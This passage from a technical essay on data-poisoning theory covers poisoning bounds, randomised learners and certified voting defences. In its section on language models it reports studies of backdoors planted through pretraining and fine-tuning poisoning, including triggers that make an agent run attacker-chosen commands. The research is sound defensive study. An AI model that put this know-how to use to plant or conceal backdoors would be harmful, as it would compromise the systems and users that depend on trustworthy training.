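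Hanneke and colleagues reduced the problem to a coin-tossing game. The adversary chooses the coin's probability of heads. The learner sees n tosses and must predict the next one. The adversary sees all n + 1 tosses and may change up to ηn of the first n before the learner sees them. Either result can occur without tampering, so a clean-label rule would not restrict the adversary.

Suppose the coin is fair, n = 10,000, and the learner predicts whichever result is more common. The number of heads has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. If the next toss is heads, the adversary wants a majority of tails, which it gets without changing anything about half the time. It needs more than 150 changes only if the honest tosses include more than 5,150 heads, which happens about once in 740 games. With a budget of 1.5% (150 tosses), the adversary therefore makes the learner wrong more than 99.8% of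 the time, whereas a blind guess would be wrong only half the time.

Every deterministic learner has the same weakness, though the coin may differ. A sensible learner predicts tails after seeing only tails, and heads after seeing only heads. If it does not, the adversary can pick a coin that always lands the same way, and the learner will always be wrong. As a coin's probability of heads goes from 0 to 1, a sensible learner's probability of predicting heads changes continuously from 0 to 1, so for some coin each prediction has probability 1/2 before the adversary changes any tosses. By Talagrand's inequality, the adversary can then force either prediction by changing √(n · ln(2n)) tosses, with a failure probability of at most 1/n. For 10,000 tosses, this is about 315 changes.

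With a larger budget, the adversary can pick a coin that should be easier to predict. If the learner uses the majority rule, the adversary could pick a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, change enough tails to heads to make it look fair, and then force the wrong prediction. About 1,530 changes are enough, according to the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues. The learner is then almost always wrong, whereas someone who knew the coin's bias would be wrong 40% of the time.

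Deterministic learners can still do well when labels are nearly reliable. Hanneke and colleagues gave one whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible error, plus a term of order dη. The constant must be at least 2, because when labels are fair coin flips, the best possible error is 50% and the learner's error is close to 100%.

### A random threshold

The majority rule fails because it depends on whether the share of heads is above 0.5, and with a fair coin the share is always close to 0.5. Suppose instead that the learner draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6, and predicts heads if the share of heads exceeds it. Let η be 0.01, so the adversary can move the share by 0.01.

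If the coin is fair and the next toss is heads, the adversary lowers the share of heads from about 0.50 to about 0.49 to make the learner predict tails. This changes the prediction only if the threshold lies between these two values, which has probability 0.05, so the learner's error rises from 50% to 55%. If the next toss is tails, the adversary raises the share instead, with the same effect on the error. Against the majority rule, the same 100 changes would raise the error to about 98%.

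Once the learner has drawn its threshold, it follows a deterministic rule, so the √n theorem applies. The table shows the theorem's results for a fair coin and an adversary that wants the learner to predict tails. The last two columns give the number of changes that makes the attack succeed 99% of the time, first by direct calculation and then by the theorem.

| Threshold | Chance of predicting tails on honest data | Changes needed | Budget in the theorem |
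|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 116 | 230 |
| 0.49 | 2.3% | 216 | 289 |
| 0.48 | 0.003% | 316 | 386 |
| 0.45 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 616 | 760 |
| 0.40 | 9 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1,116 | 1,448 |

For most thresholds below 0.5, the initial probability of predicting tails is exponentially small, and 100 changes are far too few to change the prediction. For most thresholds above 0.5, the learner predicts tails anyway. Its 50% error on honest data comes almost entirely from the draw of the threshold, which the adversary cannot influence.

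A wider range gives more protection against the adversary but makes the learner worse on honest data. If the threshold lies between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, the adversary gains at most η/(2w). On honest data, the learner sometimes predicts tails for a coin that favours heads. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + u, for u between 0 and w, this increases the error by u(w − u)/w, which is at most w/4. The sum w/4 + η/(2w) is smallest at w = √(2η), where it equals √(η/2). For η = 0.01, the excess error is then at most about 7 percentage points.

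### The best rate for randomised learners

The random threshold is only an illustration, but no learner can achieve an error of lower order than √η for the coin. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that the best excess error randomised learners can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This answered a question Hanneke and colleagues had left open.

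The lower bound can be shown with a single coin and η = 0.01. A learner that does well on honest data must usually predict tails for a coin with 40% heads and heads for a coin with 60% heads. If its probability of predicting heads rises from 0 to 1 between these two coins, it must rise by at least 0.1 over one of the ten steps of 0.02 between them.

The adversary picks the coin in the middle of that step. It makes the training tosses look as if they came from a coin whose probability of heads is 0.01 lower if the next toss is heads, and 0.01 higher if the next toss is tails. The error rises by about half of 0.1, or 5 percentage points. The random threshold does as well as possible against this attack because it spreads the rise evenly over the ten steps. For general η, the interval's length is of order √η and each step's length is 2η, so the rise over some step is of order √η.

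Now suppose there are d newsletters, each with its own share of readers who mark it as spam. Only about n/d training examples concern the newsletter in the test message. The adversary can use its whole budget on those examples and so control a fraction dη of them, which raises the excess error to order √(dη). The proof draws each newsletter's share independently at random so that a learner can't infer it from the other newsletters.

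Collecting more data does not remove the problem. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for every learner there is a single distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of this order for infinitely many sample sizes n.

Their own learner uses *exponential weights*. It picks a hypothesis at random with probability proportional to exp(−tL), where L is the share of training examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. Replacing a share η of the examples changes each L by at most η, so it changes the probability of each hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With m hypotheses to choose from, two effects limit the learner's accuracy:

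- The attack can change the probability of any prediction by at most 4tη.
- The random choice raises the mean error on the training data by at most (ln m)/t above that of the best hypothesis.

Increasing t makes the learner more accurate but less stable. Setting t = √((ln m)/η) makes both the instability and the loss of accuracy of order √(η · ln m). Methods for differential privacy use the same rule, because they too must limit how much the output depends on any one example.

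For the coin, the two hypotheses are "always heads" and "always tails". With η = 0.01, t is about 8.3. Direct calculation for long sequences of tosses then gives a worst-case excess error of about 6.5 percentage points, slightly lower than with the best random threshold.

If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a random subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples to select a finite set of representative hypotheses. The subsample is so small that it usually contains no altered example. The full upper bound on the error is 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only if dη is less than about 4 in a million. As with reliable labels, the theorem shows how the error grows but gives no useful figure for most realistic cases.

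### Random choices that the adversary can see

Some randomised learners are safe only while their random choices stay hidden from the adversary. For the coin, another good rule is to predict the more common result in a random subsample of 1/η tosses. With η = 0.01, the subsample has 100 tosses and the adversary controls about one of them on average, which raises the error by about 8 percentage points. But if the adversary knows which 100 of the 10,000 tosses the learner will use, it can change all of them.

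With the random threshold, the adversary gains nothing by looking. Whatever the threshold is, its best move is to push the share of heads as far as it can in one direction. Chornomaz and colleagues turned this observation into a general method that works for any randomised learner with two possible predictions:

1. For the given training data and test item, find the probability that the original learner would predict heads.
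2. Draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Predict heads if the number is at most that probability.

On any fixed training set, the new learner predicts heads exactly as often as the original one. An adversary that wants tails does best to minimize the probability in step 1, whether or not it has seen the random number. The original guarantee therefore still holds when the random number is public. Applying the method to the majority of a random subsample gives a rule that compares the share of heads among all n tosses with a random threshold.

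Once the adversary has seen the random number, it faces a deterministic learner, and every deterministic learner fails on some coin. But the adversary had to pick the coin before the learner drew the number. If the learner draws a threshold of 0.57, it is vulnerable on a coin that lands heads 57% of the time but safe on a fair coin.

Differences between training runs can also protect against evasion. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, considers adversaries who can alter a test input within set limits. The paper assumes that some hypothesis in the class gives every altered input its original label. A single model that withstands all permitted alterations of its training inputs may still be vulnerable on a constant share of new inputs, however large the training set. But for most inputs, no single alteration causes errors in a majority of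 models trained on different random subsamples, so a majority vote among them is robust. The number of training examples needed grows linearly with d, the VC dimension of the class.

### What concentration implies for randomised learners

The √n theorem still applies to a randomised learner if the bad property depends only on the training set. For example, let g(T) be the probability, over the learner's random choices, that the learner gets the test item wrong after training on T. Then "g(T) is at least 0.55" depends only on T.

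In the earlier example with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, suppose there are 10,000 fair tosses and the next toss is heads. On honest data, g(T) has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.025. It is at least 0.55 in about 2.3% of samples, and changing 216 tosses raises that share to 99%. But when g(T) is 0.55, the learner is still right 45% of the time. Raising g(T) to 0.9 in a typical sample would take about 800 changes, and honest data produce a value that high with probability below 10⁻⁵⁷.

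More generally, if replacing one example changes g by at most κ, then b replacements raise it by at most bκ. By McDiarmid's inequality, g is also rarely more than a few multiples of κ√n from its mean on honest data. A small κ therefore limits the attack directly, and it also makes training sets with a much higher g too rare for the theorem to help the adversary much. For the random threshold, κ is 1/(0.2n), or 0.0005, so 100 replacements raise g by at most 0.05.

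Random choices do not help if they leave κ large. With a threshold drawn between 0.499 and 0.501, κ is 0.05, a hundred times as large. The learner then always predicts tails when the share of heads is below 0.499, which happens in about 42% of honest samples. An adversary who wants tails can raise this to 99% with about 126 changes, only ten more than against the majority rule.

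## Comparison with measured attacks and certified defences

The theorems hold for every deterministic learner, including large neural networks trained on text from the web. They do not show whether anyone could carry out the attacks on such a network, or how many altered examples would make a particular one fail.

### What a real attacker may lack

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) lists three requirements of the universal attacks: the attacker must know the clean data, the learner must be deterministic, and training on honest data must already produce the bad property some of the time. Mahloujifar helped design those attacks, so the list is unlikely to be biased against them.

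Their own attack needs none of these. Suppose several companies pool their mail to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know how much of the others' mail is negative in tone. It contributes poisoned messages without seeing anyone else's, then guesses the answer from how the finished filter labels certain messages. In tests on census records and Enron emails, such guesses were right more than 90% of the time when about 10% of the data were poisoned. In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1,000 would be poisoned, compared with 303 in the √n theorem, though the two attacks have different aims. Chase and colleagues note that attackers who cannot see the clean data are provably weaker than those who can.

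In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues defended generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, using the comparison to encryption described earlier. Defenders have good reason to make such assumptions, especially when much of the training text is public and an attacker can download a similar collection, but the assumptions are a poor guide to what attackers can do today. The polynomial-time attack also requires running the learner on data sets the attacker constructs, which takes the training code or a faithful copy. By the earlier estimate, it needs about 10¹³ training runs for a million examples, and few attackers could afford even one training run of a large language model.

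The attack also assumes that the attacker can replace training examples. Someone who posts documents on the web can add to a training set but usually can't remove what others have written. For some learners, this makes the attack impossible. The filter that rejects the invoice only when its training data contain no other invoice from the same supplier is safe if such an invoice is already there, because adding messages can't remove it. For other learners, the attack is still possible but requires more messages. The filter that rejects the invoice when messages with attachments exceed half the training set by a margin of 1.163√n is an example. With 10,000 honest messages, 233 replacements raise the chance of rejection from 1% to 99%. Additions alone would take about 470, because adding a message with an attachment raises the excess over half the training set by only half as much as replacing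 a plain message with one.

### Poisoned documents in language models

The largest published experiment on poisoning during pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model) comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The models were meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

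Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The table compares this result with the √n budget for models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. It assumes that the clean documents are independent and average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, and uses μ = γ = 0.01.

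| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate documents | Poisoned documents that sufficed | √n budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7 million | 250 | 8,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24 million | 250 | 14,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83 million | 250 | 27,700 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155 million | 250 | 37,800 |

An attack that needs only a constant number of poisoned examples is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's budget must be large enough to defeat even the most resistant deterministic learner. Less resistant learners can fail with fewer replacements, and the nearest-neighbour filter described earlier could fail after one.

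The comparison is also looser than the table suggests. Honest web text almost never pairs this trigger with gibberish, so μ is close to zero and the theorem gives the attacker no guarantee. The attack works by inserting documents that the honest source would not have produced, which the theorem's clean-label adversary is not allowed to do. The count probably stays flat because, if no clean document mentions the trigger, the poisoned documents are the only evidence about what follows it, however large the collection grows. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

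They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. When they increased the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, where the √n budget would be 96 to 303.

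The constant depends on the behaviour, however. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether the ones planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of making an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, even after a full course of clean post-training. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

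Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave irregular results. With one kind of trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the variation. When Hu and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of a fixed 100-billion-token collection and used a more effective trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%.

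*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite trend with model size. It tested attacks meant to make models prefer one of two named entities. At 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens shifted this preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning. Models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15% of the effect. The two studies test such different behaviours and training recipes that neither refutes the other. The propaganda experiment is closer to the theorem's setting because the smallest clean model already chose the favoured entity about 55% of the time.

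Adding clean data does not always weaken a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

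Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing ties the German habit to the name rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name separate the two. Some minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. The √n theorem can accommodate such effects because it puts no condition on the shape of the bad region. However, a defender who tests suspicious examples in isolation could miss the danger.

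General damage to a model depends on η, the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as η grows. The damage followed a power of η, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. A smooth model of learning would give an exponent of 2, because the parameters shift in proportion to η and, near the minimum of the error, a small shift raises the error in proportion to its square. Halder and colleagues attribute the departure from 2 to rare examples that carry much of the signal. Like the bounds for malicious and nasty noise, this result concerns average harm, and it places no limit on how much a few hundred documents can change one chosen behaviour.

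### Certificates from voting

A certified defence guarantees for each prediction that no attacker could have altered it by changing fewer than a stated number of training examples, called the *certified radius*. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for attacks that insert and delete arbitrary training examples.

Their method assigns every example to one of k groups by a fixed function of its content, trains a separate model on each group, and classifies new inputs by a vote of the models. Inserting or deleting one example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 800 models classify the invoice as legitimate and 300 classify it as spam. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 500 by at most two, so no set of 249 insertions or deletions can change the result. A replacement is one deletion plus one insertion and can affect two groups,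 so the same guarantee covers any 124 replacements.

The guarantee holds regardless of where the data came from. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked items, which are not independent of each other. The only condition is that an item's group must not depend on the other items. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoning. In this case, one takes the vote on the input that contains the trigger.

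With large language models, an answer could be certified against 250 inserted documents only if it led by at least 500 votes, which would require at least 500 models. If those models shared 260 billion tokens equally, each would train on about 520 million, far fewer than the 12 billion used for the smallest model in the table above.

### A ceiling on every certificate

The √n theorem limits what any such method can achieve. Suppose a deterministic learner gets the invoice wrong after training on a fraction μ of honest training sets. Take a training set T on which it is right, and suppose a valid certificate guarantees this verdict against any r replacements. Then no training set within r replacements of T can belong to the bad region, so the distance f(T) from T to that region exceeds r. But f(T) is rarely large. By the two-term bound derived from McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that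 the learner is right and has a certified radius of at least

√(n · ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n · ln(1/γ)/2)

replacements is at most γ. This holds however one computes the certificate. With γ = 1/2, it means that no more than half of honest training sets can yield a correct verdict on the invoice with a radius above the ceiling.

The next table compares this ceiling, for μ = 1%, with the largest median radii that Levine and Feizi reported for three image collections. One of these, GTSRB, consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

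| Data | n | Groups | Median radius, insertions or deletions | In replacements | Ceiling, replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 254 | 516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 471 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 417 |

Each published median is taken across test images for one training set, whereas the ceiling applies to one image across many training sets. The two can be compared by averaging over training sets. If every test image had a μ of at least 1%, then on average at most half of the images could have correct predictions certified beyond the ceiling.

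None of the certified radii conflicts with the bound, although the MNIST radius is about half the bound's value. A future method could exceed that value, but only for a learner that fails very rarely. Certifying 1,000 replacements on most MNIST training sets would require the learner's failure probability, μ, to be below about 3 in 100 billion.

Much of the gap comes from the voting method. If a problem has two labels and k independent votes, and the vote is wrong on 1% of unpoisoned training sets, the average lead is about 2.33√k votes, which certifies about 0.58√k replacements. With 1,000 groups and 50,000 examples, that is 18 replacements, compared with a ceiling of 471. The certificate assumes that altering a single example can flip any model's vote, which is too pessimistic for most models.

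*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. For attackers who change only labels, it calculates how many changes each model can withstand, then finds the fewest label changes that could overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes certified was up to 26.5% higher with ten groups and this calculation than with 1,000 groups and the old assumption. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

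Certificates against label changes can exceed the ceiling without contradicting the theorem, because the theorem's attacker swaps whole images for other correctly labelled ones, which an attacker who can change only labels cannot do. For the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi certified every correct prediction against 5,952 changed labels in a training set of 13,007. The ceiling for that training set at μ = 1% would be about 240 replacements.

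The ceiling can still apply when training is randomised. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies noisy training and noisy prediction together, so its guarantees cover attackers who alter both the training data and the test input. It certifies the label that the noisy process produces most often. Apart from estimation errors, that label is a fixed function of the training set, so the ceiling applies. The ceiling does not apply to guarantees about a randomised learner's probability of error, such as the optimal rates of Chornomaz and colleagues.

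Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a different limit. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs s clean examples to get a test point right, no defence can tolerate more than n/s poisoned examples in a training set of size n, up to a constant factor. For example, two possible sources of data might call for different predictions but agree except on a fraction δ of their examples. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing about δn examples. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several problems, including one in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, but not in general.

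With n = 50,000 and s = 50, the conjecture would allow a tolerance on the order of 1,000 examples, more than the 471 replacements in the table. Both limits can hold, because a learner that withstood 1,000 replacements on most training sets would need a μ below about one in 10 trillion. The conjecture also implies that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the voting models learn efficiently enough. Wang and colleagues doubled certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB just by augmenting the training images, without losing accuracy.

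### How often retraining changes a prediction

Applying the ceiling to a real system requires μ for individual test points, which has rarely been measured directly at full scale. Ordinary test error gives only the average over test points. The vote of 50 models on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 30% of test images, but that figure does not show whether the same images are misclassified after every training run.

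The models in a vote each train on different data, so their disagreement gives some idea of the spread. On CIFAR-10, the 50 models each saw about 1,000 images and averaged 56% accuracy. On MNIST, models that saw about 50 images were right 77% of the time, and those that saw about 20 were right 50% of the time. For any one test image, the share of wrong votes estimates μ, but only for training sets this small. Levine and Feizi also gave each model its own random seed, so some of the disagreement may come from the training process rather than the data.

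Showing with 95% confidence that μ is below 1% for one test point would take 299 training runs without a failure, each on a freshly drawn, full-sized training set. Retraining on the same data with new seeds would not be enough, because it doesn't vary the draw of the data, which is what the attacker manipulates.

A rough value of μ would be enough for many purposes. For the largest model in the first table, with 155 million documents, lowering μ from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million raises the ceiling for γ = 0.01 only from about 37,800 to 56,600 documents, still less than 0.04% of the collection. The average budget in the theorem would reach 1% of the documents only if μ were as small as e⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰, and no feasible number of training runs could distinguish that value from one in a hundred million.
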